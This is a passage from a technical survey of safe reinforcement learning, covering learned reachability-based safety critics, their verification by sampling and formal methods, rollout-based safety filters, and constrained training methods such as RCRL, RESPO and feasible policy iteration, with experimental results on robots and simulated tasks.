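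After further training on smaller tracks, the filter ran on a physical model car at up to 1.5 metres per second, on a track that was not in its training data. The car completed ten laps without a collision, despite a delay of about 50 milliseconds between measurement and action. Without the filter, it collided three times in the first lap. A motion-capture system supplied the car's position because the car's own laser scanner was too slow to track it reliably at high speed.

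The method still draws its training states from the whole state space. Feng and colleagues expect this to scale poorly to tasks with many contacts, such as handling objects, where most combinations of positions and speeds never occur. They suggest collecting states from complete simulated runs instead, which would concentrate training on states the robot can reach.

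## Checking a learned safety value function

The proof that a safety filter works relies on the safe set being controlled invariant. With a safety critic $V_\theta$, the filter has only a learned set, the states where $V_\theta \le 0$, and network errors can destroy that property. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, give two conditions that the learned set must meet for a fallback policy $\pi$, in a system without disturbance:

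$$V_\theta(s) \le 0 \ \Rightarrow\ h(s) \le 0, \qquad\qquad V_\theta(s) \le 0 \ \Rightarrow\ V_\theta\big(f(s,\pi(s))\big) \le 0$$

The first condition means that no state in the set violates the constraint, and the second means that the fallback policy always keeps the system in the set. Both have to hold at every state in the set. A low average error isn't enough, because the system may pass through one of the few states where a condition fails.

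### How a tiny error can cause a failure every time

Suppose a critic for the puck from the earlier examples is exact except in one small patch just beyond the true boundary, at positions 2.5 to 2.7 and speeds 1.58 to 1.65. It outputs −0.3 there, but the true values are mostly positive. The patch makes up 0.033% of the learned safe set, and a test on 1,000 random states from that set would miss it 72% of the time.

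Starting from rest at position 0, the task policy that always accelerates enters the patch on every run. The filter should start braking at position 2.5, but it lets the puck accelerate until 2.7. The puck then needs another 2.7 units to stop, so it comes to rest at 5.4, beyond the limit of 5.

Policies trained to maximize reward often push a system towards its limits, so they can visit the boundary of the safe set far more often than random sampling does. A policy trained with the filter in place could also learn to reach states where the filter allows a high-reward action that it should block.

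Unlike the weak brakes discussed earlier, this error is in the critic rather than the model, so an engineer can look for it on a computer before the machine moves. The checks below compare the critic or its fallback policy with a model, so they can't detect errors in the model itself.

### Correcting the threshold by sampling

The simplest remedy is to accept only states with $V_\theta \le -\delta$ for some margin $\delta$. To choose the margin, an engineer can simulate the fallback policy from many states and see where it fails. If the policy avoids failure from a state, that state is safe for the length of the simulation, whatever the critic's output. An earlier method by Lin and Bansal raised the margin until no sampled state in the accepted set led to failure.

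That method is sensitive to rare errors. In the puck example, the margin has to exceed 0.3 to exclude the patch, and a margin that large also excludes every correctly labelled state with $V$ above −0.3. The safe set shrinks by 8.9%, an area about 270 times that of the patch.

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, allow some failures and calculate what the result still guarantees. They draw $N$ independent random states from the accepted set, simulate the fallback policy from each one, and count the failures $k$. They then find a violation rate $\varepsilon$ for which

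$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing at most $k$ failures if the true failure rate is $\varepsilon$. If this probability is tiny, the true rate is almost certainly lower. With confidence $1-\beta$, the share of unsafe states in the accepted set is therefore at most $\varepsilon$.

With no failures, the formula reduces to $(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \beta$, or approximately

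$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most 0.01% requires about 30,000 simulations. Reducing the chance of a wrong conclusion from 5% to $10^{-16}$ takes only about 12 times as many, or 368,000. The required number of simulations doesn't depend on the number of state variables, so the method avoids the curse of dimensionality, although each simulation may take longer for a larger system.

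Lin and Bansal tested the method on three cars that have to avoid each other, a problem with nine state variables. With 3,684,118 samples, $\beta = 10^{-16}$ and no failures, the formula guarantees that 99.999% of the accepted states are safe. Allowing 731 failures lowered the guarantee to 99.974% but increased the volume of the accepted set by about 45%.

The formula comes from scenario optimisation, a method for making decisions from random samples of an uncertain problem. Conformal prediction, which machine learning researchers use to attach error rates to predictions, gives the same bound here. Lin and Bansal prove that split conformal prediction, a common version of the method, is a special case of scenario optimisation.

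The simulations are also used to retrain the critic to predict the outcome of the fallback policy. In this retraining, errors that make a state look too safe have 1,000 times the weight of errors that make it look too dangerous. For a rocket with six state variables that has to land without entering no-go zones, the original critic gave no usable safe set at a guarantee of 99.99%, while the retrained critic gave one with a volume of 0.19.

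The guarantee covers a state drawn at random from the accepted set, so it is weaker than a hard constraint. With 3.7 million samples, the method would certify the puck's uncorrected set, including the patch, as about 99.96% safe, yet the accelerating puck would fail on every run. The filter usually switches to the fallback policy near the edge of the set, where the failure rate may be much higher than average. Lin and Bansal's guarantee also assumes no disturbance, and they leave the worst case to future work.

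### Proving a bound on the error

Formal verification covers every state instead of a sample. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, start from the residual, the amount by which a network violates the reachability equation. If the network differs from $h$ by at most $\varepsilon_1$ at the final time $T$, and the residual is at most $\varepsilon_2$ everywhere, then

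$$|V_\theta(s,t) - V(s,t)| \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2\,(T-t)$$

A solver checks the two limits by either finding a state and time where a limit may fail or proving that none exists. If it finds a counterexample, the network is trained further on points near it and checked again.

The demonstration used a double integrator, a network of only 16 hidden units and a horizon of one time unit. The solver took 23 minutes to certify an error of at most 0.30 and another 92 minutes to certify 0.243, the best result achieved. Even the tighter bound is loose, because the function that defines the target region goes no lower than −0.5. Larger networks make the solver's formulas more complex, which limits the network size it can handle in practice.

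In *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations*, Gim, Yang and Kim (2026) prove similar bounds for systems with random noise, where the value is the probability of ending in a target region. They completed the certification for a system with one state variable. They also trained networks for systems with three, four and ten variables, but only compared these with reference solutions and simulations. The error was about 1% on the slices of the ten-variable system that they checked. They warn that a low training loss or a low maximum residual over sampled points is not enough to certify a network, because the limit on the residual has to hold everywhere.

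Even a proven error bound does not make the learned fallback policy safe. Suppose the critic's error is at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere. Every state with $V_\theta \le -\varepsilon$ is then truly safe. But the fallback policy picks the action with the lowest $V_\theta$, which may not be the one with the lowest $V$. Without a disturbance, the next state $s'$ satisfies only

$$V(s') \le \min_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big) + 2\varepsilon$$

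because the critic may overrate the chosen action by $\varepsilon$ and underrate the best one by $\varepsilon$. These small losses can add up over many steps and take the system out of the safe set.

### Proving that the learned set is invariant

Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by directly proving the two conditions at the start of this section, so the network does not need to be close to $V$. If it meets both conditions for some policy, its safe set is controlled invariant and contains no states that violate the constraints, although the set may be smaller than necessary.

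The networks consist of units that output either zero or a linear function of their inputs. Once we fix which units are on, the network is linear. The verifier treats whether each unit is on as an unknown and searches for a system state that breaks one of the conditions. Apart from rounding errors, it would find the puck's patch however small the patch was, because braking from there takes the puck out of the learned set.

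The search time typically grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Yang and colleagues report that verifying a fairly small network for a four-dimensional system can take more than two hours. Training on counterexamples also tends to shrink the safe set, and in some of their experiments the set disappeared. To counter this, they look for states outside the set that satisfy the constraint and from which the fallback policy enters the set in one step. A valid set stays valid when such a state is added. They verified networks for nine tasks with two to six state variables.

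*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the process by looking for whole regions of counterexamples instead of isolated ones. Decision trees divide the state space into boxes and identify those likely to contain violations. Training then uses many states from each of those boxes. The formal verifier still makes the final check. The table compares this with the earlier approach for networks with two layers of 32 units. Coverage is the certified set's share of the states from which the fallback policy avoids a violation for 100 steps.

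| Task | State variables | Coverage, earlier approach | Coverage, region search | Time, earlier approach | Time, region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 4 min | 2 min |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 97 min | 21 min |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 139 min | 33 min |
| Model racing car | 4 | none | 61.6% | over 150 min | 29 min |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 133 min | 29 min |

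The fallback policy in these tests is a simple linear controller with limits on its output, so the largest safe set may be much larger than the one these percentages refer to. The verifier also uses a neural network that approximates the motion under the fallback policy, and the safety proof assumes that this approximation is exact within the certified set. An error there can void the guarantee, so Clement and colleagues suggest adding a margin to cover such errors.

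A filter then used the racing car's certificate, braking if the predicted state was outside the certified set. In five simulated runs with random obstacles, the car collided in all five with the task controller alone, in four with the fallback policy alone, and in none with the filter. Five runs are too few to establish a low collision rate, and the emergency braking may explain part of the improvement. The filter also guided a physical model car around six obstacles on a previously unseen track.

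Grid methods also reach their limit at about six state variables, so formal verification has not yet provided hard guarantees for the large systems that researchers adopted neural networks to handle.

### Simulating the fallback policy at runtime

A filter can avoid relying on the critic's values by testing the fallback policy from the states that the system actually visits. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, review several methods of this kind. One is model predictive shielding, which does the following at every control step:

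1. Simulate the task policy for one step.
2. Continue the simulation with the fallback policy for a fixed time.
3. If the simulated system never violates the constraint and ends in a known safe set, such as the states in which a car is parked, apply the task policy's action.
4. Otherwise, apply the fallback policy's action.

The fallback policy must also keep the system in the known safe set once it arrives. The proof is again by induction. Suppose the fallback policy can bring the system safely from its present state to the known safe set. If the proposed action passes the test, the fallback policy can also do this from the next state. If the action fails, the filter follows the fallback policy, which works from the present state by assumption.

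This proof doesn't use the critic's values. A poor fallback policy makes the filter intervene too early, but not too late. Suppose the puck's learned fallback policy brakes at only 0.4 when the brakes can deliver 0.5. A filter that uses the exact $V$ with this policy would intervene too late, as it did with the weak brakes. Simulating the policy shows that the puck needs more room, so the filter intervenes early enough for it to stop at 5. The filter would also reject any action that leads into the mislabelled patch, because the simulated puck would run past the limit.

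Testing the fallback policy after only one step can block safe actions. For example, a delivery robot may have to cross a railway line where it must not stop. If it drove for one step and then braked, it would stop on the track, so model predictive shielding would not let it start to cross. Gatekeeper, another method in the review, looks for the longest time the robot can follow the task policy before switching to the fallback policy. It can find that driving for three more seconds and then braking will stop the robot on the far side. Kim and colleagues show that model predictive shielding is a special case of gatekeeper, which leaves the task policy in control at least as often.

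A third method, the backup control barrier function, adjusts the proposed action instead of choosing between two policies. It uses a quadratic program to keep the system in states from which the fallback policy can reach the known safe set.

A single simulation covers only one future, so the proof no longer holds if a real gust differs from the simulated one. The gameplay filter of Nguyen and colleagues simulates the fallback policy against an opponent trained to make it fail. This tests the policy under harsher conditions, but the guarantee still depends on the opponent being strong enough, as it does in adversarial training.

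### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter need not reduce the best achievable reward. They also compared two imperfect filters in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. Both filters used the same learned critic and fallback policy, so the experiment compares two ways of checking an action.

The robot was a small car with two separately driven wheels and a free-rolling rear wheel. In the Goal task, it had to reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or crossing the square wall around the area. In the Circle task, it earned more reward the faster it drove around a circle and the closer it stayed to the circle's edge, and it also had to stay inside a square wall. The policies received 72 sensor readings in the first task and 40 in the second, which is far too many dimensions to compute a value function on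 a grid.

The researchers trained the critic and fallback policy for two million steps with the discounted method from the previous section. The constraint function was 2 centimetres minus the distance to the nearest hazard. The value-based filter switched to the fallback policy when the critic's output was too high. The researchers tried several safety margins and chose 0.4 for Goal and 0.1 for Circle, which gave the best combination of high reward and few violations.

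The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action and then up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It accepted the action if the simulated car slowed below a speed of 0.01 without a violation. A separate stop policy would then apply no torque to the wheels. The fallback policy had learned to slow down near obstacles or turn on the spot until they were out of view, although it had not been trained to stop.

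Oh and colleagues used soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, to train task policies with each filter. They compared these policies with two unfiltered baselines. The first was soft actor-critic alone, with no safety measure except that a violation ended the episode and so cut off future reward. The second was constrained policy optimisation, which limits the expected cost, as in a constrained Markov decision process. They ran each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

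The rollout-based filter had no violations during training in either task with any seed. The value-based filter had some, though fewer than either baseline, and the paper attributes them to errors in the critic. These violations occurred even though the safety margin was chosen partly by counting violations, a method that would involve crashes on a physical robot.

On Goal, policies trained with the two filters earned almost the same reward as each other and matched or exceeded the unfiltered soft actor-critic. Constrained policy optimisation earned much less in the same number of steps but caught up with longer training. On Circle, the rollout-based filter gave the fastest learning and a significantly higher final reward than any other method. Oh and colleagues suggest this is because fast driving near the wall often leads to unsafe actions, and blocking them leaves more training time for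 useful driving.

The rollout-based filter needs an accurate simulator that is fast enough to run about 100 steps before each step the robot takes, whereas the value-based filter needs only the critic's output for the current state. The robot in these experiments was simulated, so the rollout-based filter could predict its motion almost perfectly, which would not be possible with a real robot.

The filter must also end each simulation in a known safe state, because 100 steps without a violation do not guarantee that step 101 is safe. The car can stop, and the walls and pillars in these tasks do not move, so a stopped car stays safe. On a busy road, another vehicle could hit it. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its designers would have to prove that some other behaviour, such as circling in reserved airspace, is safe indefinitely or at least until landing.

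## How Yu et al. build reachability into policy training

The filters described so far keep the task policy separate from the safety calculation. Reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL), which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes reachability part of the task policy's training. A single network learns both to earn reward and to stay in the safe set, and no separate filter corrects its actions.

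Yu and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that should catch objects as quickly as its motors allow. A fallback policy cannot do this because it does not optimize reward. Earlier methods trained a safe policy and a fast policy and switched between them, but RCRL trains only one policy.

### A safety value for the current policy

$V$ assumes the best possible control from now on, so it does not show whether a particular policy will fail. RCRL therefore uses a safety value for the current policy $\pi$, which is the worst value that $h$ reaches if $\pi$ chooses every action:

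$$V^\pi(s) = \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \max\{h(s),\ V^\pi(s')\}$$

$s'$ is the next state under $\pi$. The recursion is the safety Bellman equation without the minimum over actions. The dynamics are deterministic and have no disturbance, so each state has one successor.

Suppose the puck's policy always brakes at half strength, 0.25. Its stopping distance is then $2v^2$. From position 2 at speed 1.5 it stops at 6.5, so $V^\pi = 1.5$. Full braking would stop it at 4.25, so $V = -0.75$ and the state is safe, even though this policy fails from it. The states with $V^\pi \le 0$ make up the policy's safe set, which has an area of 29.8 here, compared with 42.2 for the largest safe set. No policy's safe set can extend beyond the largest one, because $V^\pi$ is never below $V$.

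### The constrained problem

Let $J^\pi(s)$ be the expected discounted reward from state $s$ under $\pi$, $S$ the largest safe set, and $S_0$ the set of possible starting states, which follow a distribution $d_0$. RCRL looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_0}\Big[J^\pi(s)\,\mathbb{1}_{s \in S} - V^\pi(s)\,\mathbb{1}_{s \notin S}\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi(s) \le 0 \ \text{ for all } s \in S \cap S_0$$

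The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. From a safe starting state, the policy must maximise reward without ever violating the constraint. From an unsafe state, a violation is certain, so the policy minimises the worst violation regardless of reward.

The constraint applies to each safe starting state separately, not to an average over them. If the starting states include the whole of the largest safe set, any policy that satisfies the constraint can start anywhere in that set without failing, so its own safe set is the largest one. RCRL's ability to recover the largest safe set therefore depends on where training starts. If the puck always started at rest at position 0, the constraint would cover only the states along a single trajectory, and the policy could fail from anywhere else.

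The same formulation can handle a limited resource, such as battery charge. If the state includes the remaining charge, $h$ can be the negative of that charge. $V^\pi$ is then positive exactly when the policy will use more charge than remains.

### A multiplier for every state

Reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single number, so RCRL adds the constraint to the objective as a term $\lambda V^\pi$, where $\lambda \ge 0$ is a Lagrange multiplier. The policy is trained to minimise $-J^\pi + \lambda V^\pi$, while $\lambda$ rises when $V^\pi$ is positive and falls when it is negative.

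For example, suppose a robot can take a fast route with $J^\pi = 10$ and $V^\pi = 1$, or a slow route with $J^\pi = 8$ and $V^\pi = -1$. The fast route scores $-10 + \lambda$ and the slow one $-8 - \lambda$, so the policy switches to the slow route once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.

RCRL gives every state its own multiplier, $\lambda(s)$, and uses a neural network to represent it because there are infinitely many states. A single multiplier for the average of $V^\pi$ would have the same problem as a budget, because safe states could offset unsafe ones. For example, values of −3 in one state and +1 in another average to −1, which looks acceptable even though the second state is unsafe.

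One obstacle remains: the objective distinguishes safe starting states from unsafe ones, but the safe set is unknown before training. Yu and colleagues therefore replace the exact Lagrangian with a surrogate that treats every starting state alike:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_0}\big[-J^\pi(s) + \lambda(s)\,V^\pi(s)\big]$$

The multipliers now separate safe starting states from unsafe ones. In a safe state, the policy can bring $V^\pi$ down to 0 or below, and $\lambda(s)$ can settle at a finite value. In an unsafe state, $V^\pi$ stays positive whatever the policy does, so $\lambda(s)$ keeps rising until it reaches a cap, $\lambda_{\max}$. If the cap is large, the reward has little effect in unsafe states, and the policy minimises the violation as the original problem requires. The paper proves that the two problems have the same solution in the limit as $\lambda_{\max}$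 goes to infinity, if each has a unique solution.

### Three learning speeds

RCRL trains four networks: a reward critic $Q_r$, a safety critic $Q$, the policy and the multiplier. It repeats these steps:

1. Take an action and record the state, the reward, the value of $h$ and the next state.
2. Update the reward critic in the usual way, and move the safety critic towards the discounted backup, with the current policy's action at the next state in place of the safest one.
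3. Adjust the policy to lower $-Q_r + \lambda(s)\,Q$.
4. Raise $\lambda(s)$ where $Q$ is positive and lower it where $Q$ is negative.

Each network's training target depends on the other networks, so the method updates the critics fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. Let $\beta_1(k)$, $\beta_2(k)$ and $\beta_3(k)$ be their respective step sizes at update $k$. The proof requires each sequence to have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, and $\beta_2/\beta_1$ and $\beta_3/\beta_2$ to shrink to zero. For example, step sizes of $k^{-0.6}$, $k^{-0.8}$ and $k^{-1}$ satisfy these conditions.

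After enough updates, the policy changes so slowly that the critics have effectively converged for the current policy, and the multiplier changes so slowly that the policy has effectively converged for the current multiplier. The proof can then treat the networks one at a time. The critics converge because their updates are contractions. The policy descends the Lagrangian to a local minimum, and the multiplier ascends it to a local maximum. Together they reach a local saddle point, where no small change to the policy or the multiplier alone would improve its objective.

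### What the proof covers

According to the theorem, the policy converges with probability 1 to a local optimum of the constrained problem. The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, finitely many states and actions, and episodes of bounded length. The network must be able to represent at least one policy that is safe from every safe starting state. All four networks must be smooth, including in the action, which is hard to reconcile with a finite set of actions because a derivative with respect to the action needs a continuous range. The 2024 survey by Ganai and colleagues likewise lists RCRL among the methods for deterministic systems, so even the ideal version offers no protection against wind or model error.

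The appendix by Yu and colleagues lists several differences between the theorem and the program they ran:

- The states and actions in the experiments are continuous.
- Whether neural networks meet the smoothness conditions in general is an open question, so the program limits the size of each update instead.
- A training run has finitely many steps, so the step sizes cannot have an infinite sum.
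- The policy acts randomly during training in order to explore, and only its average action counts in evaluation.

The program also only approximates the separation of speeds. In the quadrotor experiment, the critics' learning rate starts at 5 times the policy's, which starts at about 33 times the multiplier's. By the end of training, the critics and the policy have the same learning rate, and the policy is slower only because it is updated less often.

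Two further gaps affect safety directly. First, the proof treats the limit of the discounted backup as $V^\pi$, but with the $\gamma$ of 0.99 used in the experiments, that limit can miss a distant crash, as in the earlier example. Training on states from stored experience helps, because many of those states are closer to the crash. Second, the multiplier $\lambda$ is capped. A policy may be stuck where every small change makes things worse, with $\lambda$ at its cap and $V^\pi$ still positive at a safe starting state. This still counts as a local saddle point, so convergence alone does not ensure that the policy satisfies the constraint.

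### Three experiments, one with a known answer

On the double integrator, Yu and colleagues compared the learned set with the safe set from a grid solver, and the two boundaries nearly coincide in their plot. A planner with a constraint on its final state also found the safe set, apart from discretisation errors, while a planner with a barrier function found a smaller set. This is the only experiment in which the true safe set was known, and the system has two state variables.

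In the second experiment, a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane had to follow a circle with a radius of 1 metre, centred at a height of 1 metre. It also had to stay between 0.5 and 1.5 metres, so the top and bottom of the circle were out of bounds. The policy received 12 numbers, six for the vehicle and six for the next point on the circle. Yu and colleagues combined soft actor-critic with RCRL and with four alternatives:

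| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| RCRL | no violations, and accurate tracking within the limits |
| Barrier function as the constraint | no violations, but it flew almost horizontally |
| Safety index as the constraint | flew above the upper limit |
| Multiplier on expected cost | higher reward, with many violations |
| Fixed penalty in the reward | higher reward, with many violations |

A safety index is a hand-written, energy-like function that rises as the vehicle nears a limit or moves towards it. The safety index and the barrier function, which is also hand-written, were both very strict under the experiment's settings. In the middle of the corridor, the barrier function allowed a vertical speed of only 0.05 metres per second, and the safety index allowed 0.15. Better settings might have considerably narrowed the gap between these methods and RCRL.

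The evidence for zero violations is also limited. Each evaluation used four starting positions with the vehicle at rest, and hovering would have kept it safe in all four. Training did include moving starts, and the learned safe set shrank when the vehicle was moving vertically, as it should. But nobody computed the true safe set for comparison.

The third experiment used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks and the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium. Robots had to reach a goal while avoiding marked hazards or solid pillars. Two tasks had 76-dimensional observations. The third used a four-legged robot and had 112-dimensional observations and 12-dimensional actions. The learning algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy changes in one update. Yu and colleagues compared RCRL with plain PPO and with versions that used a multiplier on expected cost,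 a barrier function or a safety index. RCRL had the lowest violation rates, and its reward was similar or better. With a barrier function or a safety index, violation rates fluctuated near zero but did not converge to it.

### No check at runtime

RCRL shapes the policy during training, and nothing checks its actions afterwards. Unlike a filter's guarantee, RCRL's safety depends on how well one policy has learned. If an engineer retrains the policy for a new reward, $V^\pi$ also changes, and the policy has to learn to be safe again.

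Yu et al. write that their method is meant to provide safety after convergence, and that it causes more violations early in training because it explores the boundary of the safe set instead of staying well inside. Training on a physical robot would therefore need a separate safety filter.

### Random dynamics and the way back to safety

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) object in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that RCRL applies only to deterministic systems, that its training signal is weak, and that a policy starting outside the safe set may never return to it.

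The last two objections arise because $V^\pi$ takes the maximum violation over a trajectory. Suppose a trajectory has violations of 3, 5 and 2. A better policy reduces them to 1, 5 and 0, but $V^\pi$ at the start of the trajectory is still 5. And once a violation of 5 is unavoidable, the policy can keep violating the constraint by 4.9 forever without increasing $V^\pi$.

Their method, Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization (RESPO), replaces the worst violation with $C^\pi(s)$, the expected discounted sum of all violations. This sum depends on both the size and frequency of violations, and is zero exactly when the policy has zero probability of ever violating the constraint. For deterministic systems, RESPO maximises $J^\pi$ from safe starting states subject to $C^\pi = 0$, and minimises $C^\pi$ from unsafe ones.

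Minimizing the sum encourages the policy to return to the safe set. Suppose a vehicle can get back in 10 steps with violations of at most 5 each, for a total of at most 50. If it never returns, it has to keep violating the constraint, perhaps by 0.1 every 20 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, these violations add up to only 0.45, so staying outside may give the smaller sum. With $\gamma = 0.99999$, they add up to about 500, so returning gives the smaller sum. RESPO's theorem for deterministic systems uses the same argument to show that if some policy can return in finitely many steps, the optimal policy also returns, provided $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. As the example shows, a common choice such as 0.99 may not be close enough.

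In a random environment, a state may be neither safe nor doomed. RESPO therefore estimates the probability that a policy will ever violate the constraint:

$$\varphi^\pi(s) = \max\big\{\mathbb{1}_{h(s) > 0},\ \mathbb{E}[\varphi^\pi(s')]\big\}$$

Let $\varphi^*(s)$ be the probability of failure from state $s$ under a policy that minimises $C^\pi$. RESPO makes the hard constraint probabilistic by weighting the reward objective by $1 - \varphi^*(s)$ and the safety objective by $\varphi^*(s)$. For example, a state with a 30% chance of failure under this policy gives 70% of the weight to reward and 30% to reducing violations.

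A fourth network learns $\varphi^*$ at a speed between those of the policy and the multiplier. In tests, changing this speed in either direction lowered the reward. If the network learned too fast, it estimated the risk of the current policy instead of the safest one. If it learned too slowly, the multiplier could grow very large. The convergence theorem resembles RCRL's and also assumes finitely many states and actions.

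Ganai and colleagues compared RESPO with RCRL and seven other methods on six main tasks in three sets of simulated environments. In a task where a robot must press buttons among moving obstacles, RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had more than three times the violations. RCRL tended towards extremes, with high reward and many violations on one task and little of either on another. RESPO had no violations in the half-cheetah running task and earned more reward there than any other safety method, but it did not avoid violations on every task.

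These scores add up violations over time, and RESPO minimises something close to this sum, while RCRL does not. A further test showed that RESPO needs both the sum of violations and the estimate of $\varphi^*$. When the researchers gave RCRL their estimate of $\varphi^*$ but kept $V^\pi$, total violations remained very high. When they used the sum without $\varphi^*$, in a standard multiplier method with a budget of zero, there were few violations but almost no reward.

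### Enlarging the safe set at every step

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object to multiplier methods because these can guarantee a good policy only at the end of training, and the policies before then may swing between favoring reward and favoring safety. In the two-route example, the robot takes the fast route when $\lambda$ is below 1 and violates the constraint, so $\lambda$ rises. Above 1, it takes the slow route and satisfies the constraint with a margin, so $\lambda$ falls again. With only these two routes, the policy keeps alternating. If the routes form a continuous range that includes one with $V^\pi = 0$, training may settle on it.

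Feasible policy iteration has no multiplier. It repeats three steps:

1. Compute the reward the current policy earns from each state.
2. Find the policy's own safe set.
3. Improve the policy by a different rule on each side of the boundary. Inside the set, choose the action with the highest long-term reward among those that keep the system inside. Outside it, choose the action that lowers the risk most.

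The experiments with neural networks measure risk as $F^\pi(s) = \gamma^{N}$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. $F^\pi(s)$ is 0 if no violation occurs.

The policy's own safe set can never shrink, because the new policy keeps the system inside the old set. The set also grows to include any state that satisfies the constraint and from which one action leads into the old set. For example, with time steps of 0.1 seconds, the puck that brakes at half strength would stop at 5.08 if it started from position 1.8 at speed 1.28. After one step of full braking, half-strength braking would stop it at 4.95, so the new policy is safe from the original state too.

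For finite, deterministic problems, Yang and colleagues prove that this growth continues until the set is as large as possible, and that the largest error in $F^\pi$ shrinks by at least a factor of $\gamma$ per round. Reward within the safe set also never decreases between rounds. RCRL's theorem gives no such guarantee for intermediate policies. The starting policy can even be one that fails from every state.

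With neural networks, the proof no longer applies exactly. The program treats a state as safe if the learned $F$ is below 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state counts as safe even if a crash is certain, as long as the crash is at least 230 steps away. Yu et al. reason that a system that can avoid violations for long enough can often avoid them forever.

Yu et al. tested the method on four control tasks. They ran each final policy from a grid of safe states and measured how often it violated the constraint.

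| Method | Following a car | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible policy iteration | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft actor-critic with a multiplier | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8.9% |
| PPO with a multiplier | 2.8% | 8.7% | 2.9% | 100% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 4.2% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft actor-critic with a barrier function | 4.2% | 0% | 8.7% | 31.1% |

Its reward was close to that of a planner with a full model of the system, except in lane keeping, where it achieved about 75% of the planner's improvement over a random policy. The percentages are consistent with only 15 to 24 starting states per task, with three training runs each, so rare failures could have gone unnoticed. On four Safety Gym tasks, violations were close to zero but not zero. None of these tests included RCRL, so they provide no direct evidence that feasible policy iteration is better.

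### Reachability as part of the reward

In October 2026, two papers took the idea in opposite directions. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) uses reachability for guidance but returns to a budget for the constraint itself. Its policy is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages to produce an action. It can represent several distinct good actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, whereas a simpler policy might average them and hit the obstacle.

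RCRL trains its policy by calculating how a small change in the action would affect the critics' outputs. For a diffusion policy, this means tracing the effect back through every denoising step. The new method, RADPO, avoids this by generating several candidate actions, scoring them with a reward critic, and training the diffusion model to reproduce them, with more weight on those that score higher.

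Safety enters through the reward. A network learns $R(s)$, the expected value of $\gamma_c^k$, where $k$ is the number of steps until the first violation and $\gamma_c$ is a discount factor for safety. The policy then earns

$$\tilde r = r - \beta \lambda R(s')$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. A crash that is likely or near therefore costs more than one that is unlikely or distant. $R$ ignores everything after the first violation, but the penalty applies at every step, so a trajectory with repeated violations still accumulates a larger total.

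The multiplier $\lambda$ is a single number that rises when recent episodes exceed a cost budget and falls when they stay below it. The budget was 25 per episode, which allows 25 unsafe steps in these tasks, so the budget is not a hard constraint.

Simsir and colleagues tested RADPO against baselines including RESPO on ten Safety Gymnasium tasks, with six random seeds each. RADPO had the highest average reward and the lowest average cost on the two tasks where the agent drives in circles, and it earned the most reward on the two tasks where the agent must reach a goal. Results were mixed on the six tasks with a speed limit, and other methods did better on two of those. Replacing $R$ with an ordinary estimate of future cost lowered reward and raised violations on one of the goal tasks, which suggests that the timing of the first violation is useful information there.

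The comparison with RESPO is uneven because RESPO was designed for zero cost, while RADPO was allowed costs up to its budget. The paper describes reachability as a learning signal and not a safety certificate, partly because the network learns $R$ from stored experience, which mixes the behaviour of the current policy with that of earlier ones.

### Moving safety back into a filter

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, accept RCRL's goal but take safety out of the policy's objective. They argue that reward and safety often favour different actions, so training one network on both produces updates that oppose each other. Their method returns to the safety filter and trains three parts:

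- A safety critic approximates $Q(s,a)$ for the safest possible control after action $a$. Unlike RCRL's critic, it does not depend on the task policy.
- A filter network receives the state and the proposed action and outputs the action to apply.
- The task policy learns from reward alone, with the filter in place, as in the theorem by Oh and colleagues.

The filter network learns by minimising

$$\|a - a_{\text{task}}\|^2 + \lambda \max\{0,\ Q(s,a) + \delta\}$$

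where $a$ is the filter's output and $\delta$ is a safety margin. If the proposed action is safe enough, the best output is the same action. If it isn't, a large $\lambda$ makes the filter move to a safer action while changing the proposal as little as possible. This replaces the search through thousands of candidates in the car-racing study with a single pass through a network.

The same formula works when no action is safe. Let $a_Q$ be the action with the lowest $Q$. The filter's output has a total score no higher than that of $a_Q$, so

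$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,a_Q) \le \frac{\|a_Q - a_{\text{task}}\|^2}{\lambda} \le \frac{D^2}{\lambda}$$

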